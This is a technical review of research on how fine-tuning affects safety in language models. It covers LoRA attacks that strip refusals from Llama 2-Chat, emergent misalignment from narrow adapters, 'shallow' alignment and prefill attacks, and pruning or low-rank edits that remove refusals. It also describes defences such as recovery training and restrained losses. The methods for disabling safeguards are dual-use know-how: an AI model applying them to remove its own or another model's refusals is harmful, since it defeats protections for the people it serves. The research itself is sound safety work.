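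*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) tested how far a deliberate attack could weaken the safeguards of a much larger model. Llama 2 70B was then the most capable model with publicly available weights, and Meta had invested heavily in its safety training. The attack reduced the model's refusal rate to about 1%, using one graphics processor and less than $200.

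On a standard set of 520 harmful requests, the altered model refused five. On a second set of 783 requests that the researchers wrote with the help of GPT-4, the original model refused 744 and the altered one refused five. It also answered most requests about copyright, a further category that the training data had not covered. The 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2-Chat lost nearly all their refusals too.

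General ability did not decline. The 70B model's score rose from 62% to 63% on the MMLU exam and from 82% to 83% on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. For the second set of harmful requests, the researchers counted refusals in two ways, by searching automatically for refusal phrases and by having a person read every response, and used the higher count. A refusal count doesn't show how useful or accurate the harmful answers are.

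LoRA makes such attacks cheaper and produces a small adapter file that others can download and add to the model. Lermen and colleagues withheld their data, altered weights and exact methods for this reason. They point out that a developer cannot recall published weights, and recommend that developers test what fine-tuning can do to a model before releasing it.

The result shows that at least one low-rank change removes refusals from this model, but not that refusal depends on only a few weight directions. Changes that remove refusals could be plentiful, like the good solutions that Aghajanyan and colleagues found in small random subspaces. Researchers would have to compare many successful changes, or measure the curvature of safety behaviour directly, to tell which explanation is right.

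### Broad misalignment from one adapter

Fine-tuning can damage more than a model's refusal of harmful requests. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful or malicious answers to ordinary, unrelated questions, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on matched control data did not have this effect. Later that year, Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with a single rank-1 LoRA adapter, using narrow datasets such as bad medical advice.

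In a rank-1 adapter (r = 1), B is one column and A is one row, so Ax is a single number. The adapter adds that number times αB to the output of its matrix. The weight change therefore always shifts the activations at that point along the same line, by an amount and sign that depend on the input. Later layers can turn this shift into many different effects. A rank-1 weight change is thus closely connected to an activation direction, although calculating them does not involve the curvature of a loss.

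In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-14B and risky financial advice. They also found emergent misalignment with a single rank-1 adapter, as well as with rank-32 adapters throughout the model. They sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions and had another model judge the answers.

They also ran StrongREJECT, a benchmark of openly harmful requests, and saw no strong effect. The adapter made the model give bad answers to innocent questions but left its responses to harmful requests largely unchanged. Emergent misalignment and the removal of refusals are therefore different failures, and a low score for one is weak evidence about the other.

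Rao and colleagues first found that 40 examples of good advice sharply reduced the model's misalignment, and that a second round of bad advice did not bring it back. But the good answers in the training data were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the model became misaligned again in the second round.

Turner and colleagues also reported that the adapter's direction turned abruptly during training. Rao and colleagues saw a similar turn in the first phase of training but not in later phases, and it did not consistently coincide with changes in behaviour. A sudden turn is therefore an unreliable warning sign of such changes.

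Also in 2025, Soligo and colleagues computed the average difference between a misaligned model's activations on misaligned and aligned answers, which gives a direction for each model. These directions were very similar across models trained on different bad-advice datasets, mostly with cosine similarities above 0.8. Removing the direction reduced misalignment.

That similarity depends on the format of the data. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied newer open models, including Qwen3.5-27B, Gemma-3-27B and Olmo-3.1-32B. In Olmo, the average cosine between the directions from medical and financial advice was 0.77, but between those from medical advice and insecure code it was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made that model more misaligned. When the content stayed the same, training data written as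 code caused, on average, about half as much emergent misalignment as data written as advice or ordinary chat.

Li and colleagues could also predict, before any fine-tuning, which questions would bring out bad answers. They measured how far each question's activations lay from the average for the training questions. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, nearer questions led to worse answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. Individual scores are noisy, because they came from a judge model whose ratings correlated only about 0.6 with human ratings, but the pattern held in all 12 cases. Ordinary generalisation from similar examples is therefore a more likely explanation than a universal switch to a malicious personality.

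### Why the broad solution wins

Training on bad medical advice rewards a model only for giving bad medical advice, yet the model also misbehaves on other subjects. In a 2026 follow-up, Soligo and colleagues compared this broad solution with a narrow one, in which the model misbehaves only in the training domain. The narrow solution exists, but the broad one was easier to reach. The broad solution was also more efficient, meaning that it reaches a lower training loss for a weight change of a given size, and more stable, meaning that its loss rises less when the weights are disturbed.

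Both properties correspond to features of the loss landscape. A solution that lowers the loss a lot over a short distance lies in a direction where the starting slope is steep, and gradient descent moves further along steep slopes. A more stable solution would have lower total curvature, which determines how much random disturbances raise the loss on average. Having both properties does not imply that the path to the broad solution lies along a dominant eigenvector, because slope and curvature are different quantities.

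In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to reach less harmful solutions without changing the data. They trained Qwen2.5-32B with LoRA on risky financial advice, using several learning-rate schedules. Some schedules repeatedly raised the rate to push the weights out of one loss valley and into another. If a schedule had found a narrower solution, the model would have behaved better at the same or lower training loss. The largest such difference was small and shrank as they tested on more questions.

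In most of Zhang and colleagues' other runs, too, misalignment grew as the training loss fell. The experiment varied only the schedule, so it doesn't rule out a narrow solution under a different training objective. They also leave open whether their runs ended in the same minimum or in different but equally bad minima.

These models may be unusual in other ways. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 narrowly trained models, six of them emergently misaligned. Even on unrelated web text, fine-tuning's changes to the activations over the first few tokens often revealed the subject of the training data. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of this trace. A rank-1 adapter trained on one kind of bad advice can show what a small update is capable of, but it may therefore be a poor guide to the effects of training on broad,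 mixed data.

### Whether LoRA is riskier than full fine-tuning

In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) found one setting in which LoRA preserved less of the original model's safety than full fine-tuning, even though LoRA trains fewer parameters. They studied LLaVA-v1.5, a pair of models that answer questions about images. The developers built them by fine-tuning Vicuna, a text-only language model, on conversations and image questions, and some of that data was harmful. An automatic filter flagged 247 unsafe examples and probably missed others.

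Zong and colleagues tested the models on text-only harmful requests, then retrained the models without the flagged examples and repeated the test. The table shows attack success rates, in percent, on two sets of requests, AdvBench and the unsafe half of XSTest.

| Training | 7B, AdvBench | 7B, XSTest | 13B, AdvBench | 13B, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Vicuna) | 3.3 | 9.5 | 0.4 | 5.5 |
| Full, original data | 6.5 | 26.5 | 2.1 | 10.0 |
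| LoRA, original data | 10.6 | 31.0 | 4.4 | 14.5 |
| Full, cleaned data | 5.8 | 22.5 | 1.7 | 6.5 |
| LoRA, cleaned data | 6.0 | 21.5 | 1.0 | 10.5 |

On the original data, LoRA was less safe in all four comparisons. On the cleaned data, it was slightly worse in one, slightly better in two, and four points worse for the 13B model on XSTest, a difference of eight out of 200 requests. Any response without a stock refusal phrase was counted as compliance, so differences of this size may not mean much. Even with cleaned data, every model complied more often than the Vicuna model it came from.

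Zong and colleagues suggest that LoRA learns more readily from small amounts of data, and so absorbs the few harmful examples. This is hard to reconcile with Biderman and colleagues' finding that LoRA at common ranks learned less than full fine-tuning from code and mathematics, but preserved more of the model's earlier ability. The learning rate may explain some of the disagreement, since LoRA users generally choose higher rates.

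To control for how well the models learned the new task, Shuttleworth and colleagues compared RoBERTa models that had reached equal accuracy on it. LoRA usually caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning, but at high learning rates it caused more. They also trained the model on six tasks in a row, merging each LoRA adapter into the weights before starting the next task. Each task added its own intruder dimensions, and performance on earlier tasks fell faster than with full fine-tuning.

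The evidence doesn't show that either LoRA or full fine-tuning is riskier in general. Harmful examples, a high learning rate and repeated rounds of training can each make LoRA more damaging to safety, but none of these is a property of low rank itself. Springer and colleagues compare the two methods on harmless data, and other groups have built LoRA variants meant to preserve safety.

### Adding refusals with LoRA

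Safety training can also damage other abilities. Training a model to reason at length before answering often makes it less safe, and full fine-tuning on refusals then makes it worse at reasoning, an effect known as the safety tax. Xue and Mirzasoleiman tried LoRA on three reasoning models that DeepSeek had derived from Qwen and Llama, with 7, 8 and 14 billion weights. They measured safety on 310 harmful requests from StrongREJECT and on BeaverTails, and reasoning on mathematics, science and two programming tests.

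LoRA made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did and kept their reasoning close to the original level, with some small losses, for example in the 14B model's programming. The adapters had rank 1, and higher ranks did not improve the trade-off between safety and reasoning. In the 14B model, adapting only one of the three matrices in each feed-forward block worked as well as adapting all three. Adapting 16 middle layers out of 48 was nearly as good as adapting every layer, but adapting 16 early or late layers gave worse results.

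To explain this, Xue and Mirzasoleiman analysed a linear model that has learned one task and then learns another through LoRA. The two tasks depend on perpendicular sets of inputs. If the new task needs rank r₀ and the adapter has a higher rank r, the loss on the old task is at most about

C × (r − r₀) / (stable rank of the old task's weights)

where C is the loss from always predicting zero. The surplus rank does harm because training uses it to cancel parts of the old solution, which look like noise from the new task's point of view. With seven surplus ranks, the bound is 6% of C if the old task has a stable rank of 118.5, but 45% if it has a stable rank of 15.5. In the same model, full fine-tuning destroys the old solution completely.

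On this account, LoRA works well for refusals because refusing is a simple skill and reasoning is a complex one. To check this, the researchers added refusals to Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a model trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length. LoRA no longer gave a good balance between safety and usefulness, which they attribute to instruction following being simpler and lower-rank than reasoning. But the model was also much smaller than the others, which could equally explain the result.

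They also found that in most parts of the 14B model, LoRA's weight changes overlapped less with the original weight matrices than those from full fine-tuning did, which they suggest may protect reasoning. Shuttleworth and colleagues, by contrast, attribute forgetting to new directions that are unlike the original ones. The two findings are compatible if forgetting depends on the size of the change, because a change in an unfamiliar direction becomes an intruder dimension when it is large but doesn't alter the leading singular vectors when it is small.

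When Xue and Mirzasoleiman went further and removed all of the update's overlap with the 64 leading singular directions of the original matrices, the model became less safe. Scaling up the rest of the update restored its safety and, on some tests, gave a slightly better trade-off than ordinary LoRA. At least part of the refusal behaviour had therefore depended on directions the original model already used heavily.

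## Safety training that changes only the first few words

A rank-1 update can teach a model to refuse, perhaps because a refusal depends on so few words. Once a response has begun with "I cannot", the rest is mostly ordinary text continuation. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety training relies on this, changing the probabilities of the first few tokens of a response and leaving the later ones mostly unchanged. The paper calls this shallow alignment.

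### The evidence by token position

Qi and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B before and after safety training. For each of 330 harmful requests from the HEx-PHI benchmark, they had a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo without working safeguards write a harmful answer. At every position in an answer, they gave both versions of a model the request and the answer so far, and computed the KL divergence between their predictions for the next token. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. A safety-trained model that has produced the start of a harmful answer therefore continues it much as the original model would.

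Even without safety training, the base models give far fewer harmful answers when their response is started for them with a refusal. With no opening supplied, the Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests and the Gemma base model to 85.4%. When the researchers began the response with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. None of the five refusal openings they tried left a rate above 16.4%. The safety-trained versions begin with one or two stock refusal phrases in about 96% of cases, so training could make a model look safe in a standard test just by making those phrases likely.

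*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 at the first tokens to about 0.5 later. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) tested 50 open models and got harmful answers from all of them by supplying the opening words of the response. Larger models were generally no more resistant.

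The divergence also reflects changes unrelated to safety. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025), which studied preference training in general using direct preference optimisation, reports the same early peak. Bach and colleagues found that the tokens a base model favours more than its safety-trained version does are mostly punctuation, formatting and common words. Later tokens also change more than the word "shallow" suggests. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how far training lowers the log-probability of each token in an unsafe response. With baseline training, the average drop at positions 20 to 100 was 3.3, which makes a typical token about 27 times less likely. A staged curriculum increased the average drop to 9.0 and made the models harder to push into unsafe responses with a harmful opening.

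### Why later tokens learn so little

Qi and colleagues point to the training data. People who write example refusals do not begin them with half a harmful answer. Reinforcement learning scores responses the model generates itself, so a model that always opens with a refusal is never penalized for what it would do after a different opening.

Another reason is that the later tokens of a refusal produce small gradients. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the log-odds of the correct token has size 1 − p, where p is that token's probability. It is 0.9 when p is 0.1 and 0.01 when p is 0.99. A base model can already continue a refusal fluently, so it gives the later tokens high probability even before safety training.

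In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) state this as a theorem. If the base model gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its next-token probabilities is smaller than C√(2ε), where C bounds how fast the model's raw scores can change with the weights. For ε = 0.01, the limit is 0.14C. But in the two Llama base models they measured, the average probability levelled off at around 0.5. At that value, the bound is looser than one that holds for any prediction, so it adds no information. Lyu and colleagues treat their measurements as support for a weaker version of the assumption, which seems fair because the probability rose sharply after the first few positions.

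### How quickly fine-tuning reverses it

Qi and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. Because the model had learned to refuse, it gave the opening words of those answers a low probability. The first positions therefore had the highest loss and by far the largest gradients, and fine-tuning changed the model's predictions most at those positions.

The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. With batches of 64, six steps are fewer than four passes through the data. An attack counted as successful only if GPT-4 gave the response the worst score on a five-point scale.

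### A refusal that depends on one token

A small calculation shows how a change this fast can look from the side of the weights. It is an illustration, not a measurement of any model. Suppose the model has just two possible first tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that begins a compliant answer. The margin m is the refusal token's score minus the other token's score, and the probability of refusal is

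p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

The last layer computes the scores by multiplying a matrix, which has one row per token, by a vector h that summarises the request. Subtracting 4h/‖h‖² from the refusal token's row lowers its score by 4, and adding the same vector to the other token's row raises that token's score by 4. Together these changes lower the margin by 8, and the update has rank one because both rows change along h.

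| Margin | Probability of refusal, p | Curvature, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.045 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| −3 | 0.047 | 0.045 |

Starting from a margin of 5, the first two units of movement lower the probability of refusal by only four percentage points, and the next three lower it by 45. The curvature in the table is the Fisher information with respect to the margin. It is about 38 times as large where the probability of refusal is 50% as at the start. Curvature measured where the model refuses confidently therefore understates the risk that a larger change in the margin will sharply reduce refusal. For the whole move, the second-order formula for the KL divergence, applied at the starting point, gives 0.21, while the true value is 2.99.

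Springer and colleagues use the Fisher matrix at the starting weights and assume it varies only by constant factors along the fine-tuning path. This approximation may be good enough for a theorem about how fast the damage grows, but it could give badly wrong forecasts of how much damage a given update will do if real refusals resemble this example.

The plateau also does not hinder training on compliant answers. The loss for the compliant token is −log(1 − p), and its slope with respect to the margin is p, which starts at 0.993. The slope is therefore close to its maximum of 1 where refusal looks most stable. More training on refusals would do little to widen the margin, because the slope of the refusal loss has a magnitude of only 0.007. A random change to the weights is much less dangerous than a directed one. In Llama-2-7B, whose output matrix has 131 million weights, a random change to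 that matrix of the same size as the rank-one update would typically shift the margin by less than 0.001.

### Training on recoveries

Qi and colleagues' first remedy is to train the model to refuse after a bad start. Each example has a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. The model sees the request and the first k tokens of the harmful answer, and training raises the probability of the refusal from there:

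loss = α × average of −log p(r | x, first k tokens of h) + (1 − α) × average of −log p(y′ | x′)

The second term keeps the model's answers y′ to harmless requests x′ unchanged. The researchers set α to 0.2. They set k to zero half the time and otherwise drew it uniformly from 1 to 100. They had no access to Meta's safety training, so they applied this objective to the finished Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 256 harmful examples. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

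| Test | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Request with an optimised suffix | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Worst result over many sampling settings | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Fine-tuned on harmful examples | 88.9 | 55.2 |
| Fine-tuned on Samsum, a set of dialogue summaries | 23.4 | 2.1 |

The model's win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. Recovery training worked best against the supplied openings the model had been trained on. It gave little protection against fine-tuning on harmful examples, so extending safe behaviour beyond the first few tokens did not make it hard to remove by changing the weights.

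Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tested models trained this way with much longer harmful openings. After a 500-token opening, a recovery-trained Gemma 2 refused between 47% and 61% of the time, depending on the benchmark, while the ordinary model almost never refused. Fifty steps of fine-tuning on Alpaca, a harmless instruction dataset, then cut the recovery-trained model's refusal rate after a 100-token opening from 90% to 10%. This need not conflict with the Samsum result above, which measured refusals from the first token rather than from the middle of an answer. The recovery-trained Llama 2 also refused more harmless requests than before, but the Gemma 2 version did not when tested on a benchmark designed to provoke such refusals.

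Lyu and colleagues found that a short harmful passage placed inside a refusal can redirect the response even after many safe tokens, so they think safety training should not aim for depth. They instead train the model to return to the refusal after such passages, each time using the most damaging of several random placements.

### Restraining the first tokens

The second remedy changes the fine-tuning loss. For the token at position t, let p_new be its probability under the model being trained and p_old its probability under the original safety-trained model. The loss at that position is

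−(2/β_t) × log σ(β_t × log(p_new / p_old))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and β_t sets the strength of the restraint. The gradient is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

w_t = 2σ(β_t × log(p_old / p_new))

This weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the model makes the training token more likely than it was at the start. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. The compliant token in the margin example starts at a probability of 0.007. When it reaches 0.5, its weight would be 0.21 with the β for the first token, 0.0004 with the β for the next four and 0.79 with the β for the rest.

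Every weight is 1 at the start, so the first few steps could weaken the model's safety training before the restraint takes effect. To prevent this, the researchers added a ten-step warm-up and also tested it separately, again on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The figures are attack success rates in percent.

| Fine-tuning data | Standard loss | Standard loss, warm-up | Restrained loss | Restrained loss, warm-up |
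|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9 | 89.4 | 29.1 | 4.6 |
| Examples of an absolutely obedient persona | 79.5 | 44.8 | 69.6 | 8.1 |
| Samsum | 23.4 | 3.8 | 23.1 | 3.2 |
| SQL Create Context (database queries) | 15.4 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.2 |

When the fine-tuning data is harmful, the restrained loss provides most of the protection, though it needs the warm-up. On the two harmless datasets, warm-up alone gives nearly all the benefit. Qi and colleagues attribute the improvement mostly to the loss, which is true of the attacks but not of ordinary fine-tuning.

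The position of the restraint also matters. A weak restraint of 0.1 on every token left the success rate after harmful training at 86.2%. A strong restraint of 2 on every token lowered it to 0.5%, but a model fine-tuned on grade-school mathematics with that restraint got only 2.1% of its answers right, compared with 41.7% with the standard loss. Restraining mainly the first five tokens kept mathematics accuracy at 37.4%.

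In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) retested the method on the database task and got almost the same result, a drop from 15.4% to 3.3%. But the method cannot stop every attack. *No, of Course I Can!* (2025) shows that harmful fine-tuning can leave the opening of a refusal intact and change what comes after it.

### Models that reason before they answer

In a reasoning model, the opening that affects safety can be much longer than five tokens. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, started a 32-billion-parameter model's reasoning with the first 200 words from a less safe model. The share of safe final answers fell from 72% to 35%.

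Their remedy uses reinforcement learning to train models to recover from flawed reasoning. Some training prompts come with the start of a flawed line of reasoning, unsafe for harmful requests and overcautious for harmless ones, and the reward depends only on the final answer. Safety scores were 12.3% higher on openly harmful requests and 21.0% higher on disguised ones than with the same training without flawed starts. Helpfulness was 7.8% higher on harmless requests that models tend to refuse. The model cannot earn a high reward by refusing everything, because it must sometimes override overcautious reasoning as well as unsafe reasoning.

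Other successors differ on whether training should affect the whole response. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains a model to reason about safety, and reports that its divergence from the base model stays high throughout responses to safety prompts but is low on general ones. *ShallowDefend* (2026) keeps the change early on purpose. The model first writes an assessment of the request and a decision, and the divergence peaks near the decision and then fades. Bach and colleagues instead penalise the tokens that the base model favours. Doing this during generation reduced the success rate of harmful four-token openings from 47.5% to 0.2%.

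*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) removes a refusal direction from the model's activations during training, at varying layers and token positions, so that the model learns to rebuild its refusal. A single direction in the activations need not correspond to a single direction in the weights.

### Few tokens and few weight directions

Shallow alignment, which concerns positions in a response, could be true without safety occupying a small subspace of the weights, and vice versa. Suppose a thousand harmful requests produce a thousand mutually perpendicular vectors h. Refusal could still depend entirely on the first token, but the rank-one update in the margin example would affect only one of the thousand requests, and the Fisher matrix would have at least a thousand sensitive directions. Conversely, a rank-1 adapter in an early layer acts at every token position, so a single weight direction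 could change a response from beginning to end.

Similarity between requests would connect the two claims. If a second request's vector has the same length as h and a cosine of 0.75 with it, the same update lowers that request's margin by 6. If the margin was 5, the model would then probably comply.

The best evidence so far comes from Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*. They froze a Llama 2 base model except for its output matrix and trained an addition to that matrix to imitate the safety-trained version. On a set of harmful requests, the rate of harmful responses fell from 66% to zero for the 7B model and from 80% to zero for the 13B model. The divergence from the safety-trained version nearly vanished over roughly the first ten tokens, but not later. The base model's final vectors must therefore already contain enough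 information to determine when to refuse. This result links the early tokens to the output matrix, but not to a small number of directions within it, because the addition to the 7B model's matrix could have any rank up to 4,096.

Gradients offer a more direct link. *Backward Lens* (2024) proves that the gradient of a weight matrix on one text has a rank of at most the number of tokens in the text. For the output matrix, the loss on a single token gives a gradient of rank one. But five decisive tokens in each of 100 examples could still give a combined gradient of rank 500, unless the examples produce similar vectors.

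Zhang, He and colleagues found that the 20 leading singular directions held 86% to 95% of the squared size of a refusal example's gradient in four models. A short text has a low-rank gradient whatever its subject, so this figure needs a comparison with short harmless answers. They also report overlaps of 0.75 to 0.94 between the directions for one refusal and those for a whole batch. These overlaps are weak evidence of shared directions if the batch's directions span most of the space, because the measure is then automatically high. Their strongest result is that moving a damaged model's weights along just 20 of these directions restored its refusals. Twenty directions can therefore be enough to repair refusal, though changes along other directions might also break it.

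A proper test would compute the Fisher matrix on harmful requests separately for the first few tokens of the response and for the later ones. Because of the plateau, it would repeat this at points along the fine-tuning path. If the two claims are linked, the first-token matrix should have only a few large eigenvalues, their eigenvectors should recur across unrelated requests, and the early fine-tuning steps should overlap with those directions far more than chance would predict. Removing the overlapping part of each step should then preserve refusals, while removing an equally large part along directions computed from harmless prompts should not.

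## Whether safety has its own directions in the weights

If refusals depended on a small set of weight directions that nothing else used, a developer could protect refusals by holding those directions fixed during fine-tuning. Two groups of researchers have tested whether such directions exist, and their conclusions seem to conflict. One group deleted parts of a model's weights and found that refusals vanished while most other abilities survived. The other decomposed the weight changes that fine-tuning produces and found no part that affected safety alone.

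### Deleting the weights that refusals depend on

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for weights in Llama-2-7B-Chat and its 13B version that matter for refusing but not for ordinary tasks. They gave each weight w an importance score:

score = average over examples of |w × slope of the loss along w|

The score for a weight w is a first-order estimate of how much the loss on each example would change if w became zero. The researchers computed the scores separately on 128 refusals of harmful requests and 128 ordinary instructions with answers. In every row of every weight matrix, they set to zero the weights that scored in the top few percent for refusals but not for ordinary answers.

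Deleting less than 3% of the weights in this way made the 7B model comply with nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Its average accuracy on six standard tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% before. When the researchers deleted the weights that scored highest for refusals without sparing any, accuracy fell to about 35%.

Guessing would score about 37.5% on average across these tests, because three offer two answers and three offer four. A model that scores 35% has therefore lost all the ability the tests measure. Some of its "compliance" is probably nonsense, since Wei and colleagues counted any response without a refusal phrase as a successful attack. A drop from 58% to 50% also removes about 40% of the model's margin over guessing, so the damage at that end of their range is not especially mild.

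Their other method gives cleaner results. For each weight matrix W, they collected the outputs it produces on refusals and used singular value decomposition to find the output directions that carry most of their size. They did the same for ordinary answers, and then subtracted from W the matrix

(I − Πᵘ) Πˢ W

Here Πˢ projects onto the leading output directions for refusals, Πᵘ projects onto those for ordinary answers, and I is the identity matrix. Suppose a matrix has two outputs, with ordinary answers along (1, 0) and refusals along (0.8, 0.6). The subtraction turns a refusal's output into (0.8, 0), which keeps the part that ordinary answers use. As a side effect, it turns an ordinary output of (1, 0) into (1, −0.48).

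Removing six refusal directions from each weight matrix, while protecting the 96 leading directions for ordinary answers, made the 7B model comply with 71% of harmful requests. Compliance rose to 97% when the requests included an adversarial suffix. Accuracy stayed at 58%. A low-rank change can therefore remove most refusals with almost no measured loss of accuracy.

Neither method locates refusal in a small region. Three percent of a 7-billion-weight model is about 200 million weights. The experiment shows that setting them all to zero, which is a single long move in weight space, breaks refusals and leaves much else working. Wei and colleagues did not measure curvature, although their score is related to it. For a weight w, the squared score is at most w² times w's diagonal entry in the empirical Fisher matrix, so a small weight with a high score must have high curvature along its own axis.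 But the matrix's leading eigenvectors may still mix millions of weights.

Wei and colleagues also tested whether freezing the weights with the highest safety scores would protect the 7B model while they fine-tuned it on harmless examples from Alpaca. With 50 examples, the attack success rate was 91% whether they froze none of the weights or 48% of them, and 85% when they froze 67%. Freezing helped noticeably only with ten examples, where it lowered the rate from 53% to as low as 23%. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original safety mechanism.

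### The weights behind harmful answers

A later team that included two of the same researchers looked instead for the weights a model needs to write a harmful answer once it no longer refuses. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) took harmful answers from jailbroken copies of each model and computed w × slope for every weight, this time keeping the sign. A negative value means deleting the weight should make the harmful answer less likely. They deleted the weights with the most negative values, again sparing those that matter for ordinary answers.

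Deleting between 0.0005% and 0.001% of all weights sharply cut harmful output in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion weights. In the Llama model, that is 40,000 to 80,000 weights. The deletion worked even when the researchers started the response with compliant words or disabled refusal first. When refusal was disabled, the models often answered harmful requests with incoherent text after the deletion. The models still did well on most tests of knowledge, mathematics and code, but they followed instructions somewhat less well and refused more harmless questions, such as those about financial advice.

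Deleting the next-ranked weights, or random weights of similar size, did not have the same effect, so the result can't be explained by the damage that any small deletion might cause. When Orgad and colleagues applied the method to factual knowledge, they could not remove it without damaging other abilities. Deleting weights selected using only malware requests also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, so the different kinds of harmful answer depend on some of the same weights.

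Safety training appears to produce the separation. Orgad and colleagues used public checkpoints to follow OLMo-3-7B through its stages of training. After supervised fine-tuning, deletion reduced harmful output mostly by triggering refusals, and the effect collapsed once they disabled refusal. From the preference-optimisation stage onwards, deletion reduced harmful output even with refusal disabled. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had instruction training but no explicit safety training, showed no separation when they disabled its refusals. The researchers acknowledge that later checkpoints have also had more training of every kind, and they did not run a controlled comparison.

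With those weights deleted, the models could still recognise harmful requests and explain why they were harmful. Fine-tuning on harmful examples then restored most of the harmful output, though some of the new answers looked like harmful instructions but had no usable content. Orgad and colleagues therefore describe the weights as necessary for harmful answers but not sufficient; a model with only those weights would not work at all.

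The same method was also applied to emergent misalignment. Deleting a small set of weights before narrow training on bad advice reduced the broad misbehaviour, though the model still learned to give the bad advice. Deleting the weights behind harmful answers did not reduce the broad misbehaviour, which is further evidence that emergent misalignment and giving harmful answers are distinct failures.

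### Taking fine-tuning updates apart

Ponkshe and colleagues analyzed weight changes instead of individual weights. For each matrix, they took the k leading output directions (left singular vectors) of the safety weight difference and formed the projection P onto them. Multiplying a later fine-tuning update by P keeps only the part whose output lies in the span of those directions, and multiplying by I − P removes that part.

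A developer's safety training usually also teaches a model to follow instructions, so the researchers repeated the work with a second difference, obtained by training base models only on safe answers from BeaverTails. They used five models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.2 1B, and Qwen2.5 1.5B, 3B and 7B.

They first fine-tuned each safety-trained model on 20,000 mathematics problems and, separately, on 4,000 harmful answers, then kept only the part of each update in the k leading directions. The share of the update's squared length inside the subspace they span grew in proportion to k, and it was the same for both updates and for random subspaces. Directions specific to safety would have contained most of the harmful update and little of the mathematical one.

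The leading directions affected behaviour more than random ones. The table shows the results when the researchers kept half of the directions in each matrix. Harmfulness is a judge's average score, on a scale of 1 to 5, after harmful training, and accuracy is the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K after mathematical training.

| Model | Measure | Before fine-tuning | Random half kept | Leading half kept | Whole update |
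|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Harmfulness | 1.74 | 2.15 | 2.61 | 3.41 |
| | Accuracy | 20 | 25 | 26 | 30 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Harmfulness | 1.30 | 1.48 | 1.66 | 2.12 |
| | Accuracy | 74 | 75 | 76 | 81 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Harmfulness | 1.47 | 1.66 | 1.81 | 2.16 |
| | Accuracy | 61 | 64 | 65 | 72 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Harmfulness | 1.55 | 1.74 | 1.92 | 2.09 |
| | Accuracy | 47 | 53 | 55 | 61 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Harmfulness | 2.80 | 3.34 | 3.51 | 4.07 |
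| | Accuracy | 13 | 22 | 25 | 36 |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the leading directions amplify whatever the model is learning, whether useful or harmful. The figures support this, but the leading directions may also be somewhat specific to harmfulness. In Llama 2 7B, the leading half kept 52% of the rise in harmfulness and the random half kept 25%, a gap of 27 points. For accuracy, the gap was 10 points. The gap was larger for harmfulness in four of the five models and about equal in Llama 3.2 1B. This is weak evidence that harmfulness and accuracy depend on partly separate directions, because harmfulness may respond more abruptly than accuracy to the size of a change, and a difference of one or two points in accuracy means little.

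A developer who suspects that a dataset is contaminated would want to remove the harmful part of an update and keep the rest. To simulate this situation, Ponkshe and colleagues trained on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers, then removed the leading directions from the update. Harmfulness and accuracy fell together, whereas harmfulness would have fallen much faster than accuracy if safety were separable. Removing the leading directions lowered accuracy more than removing random ones did, and reduced harmfulness at about the same rate.

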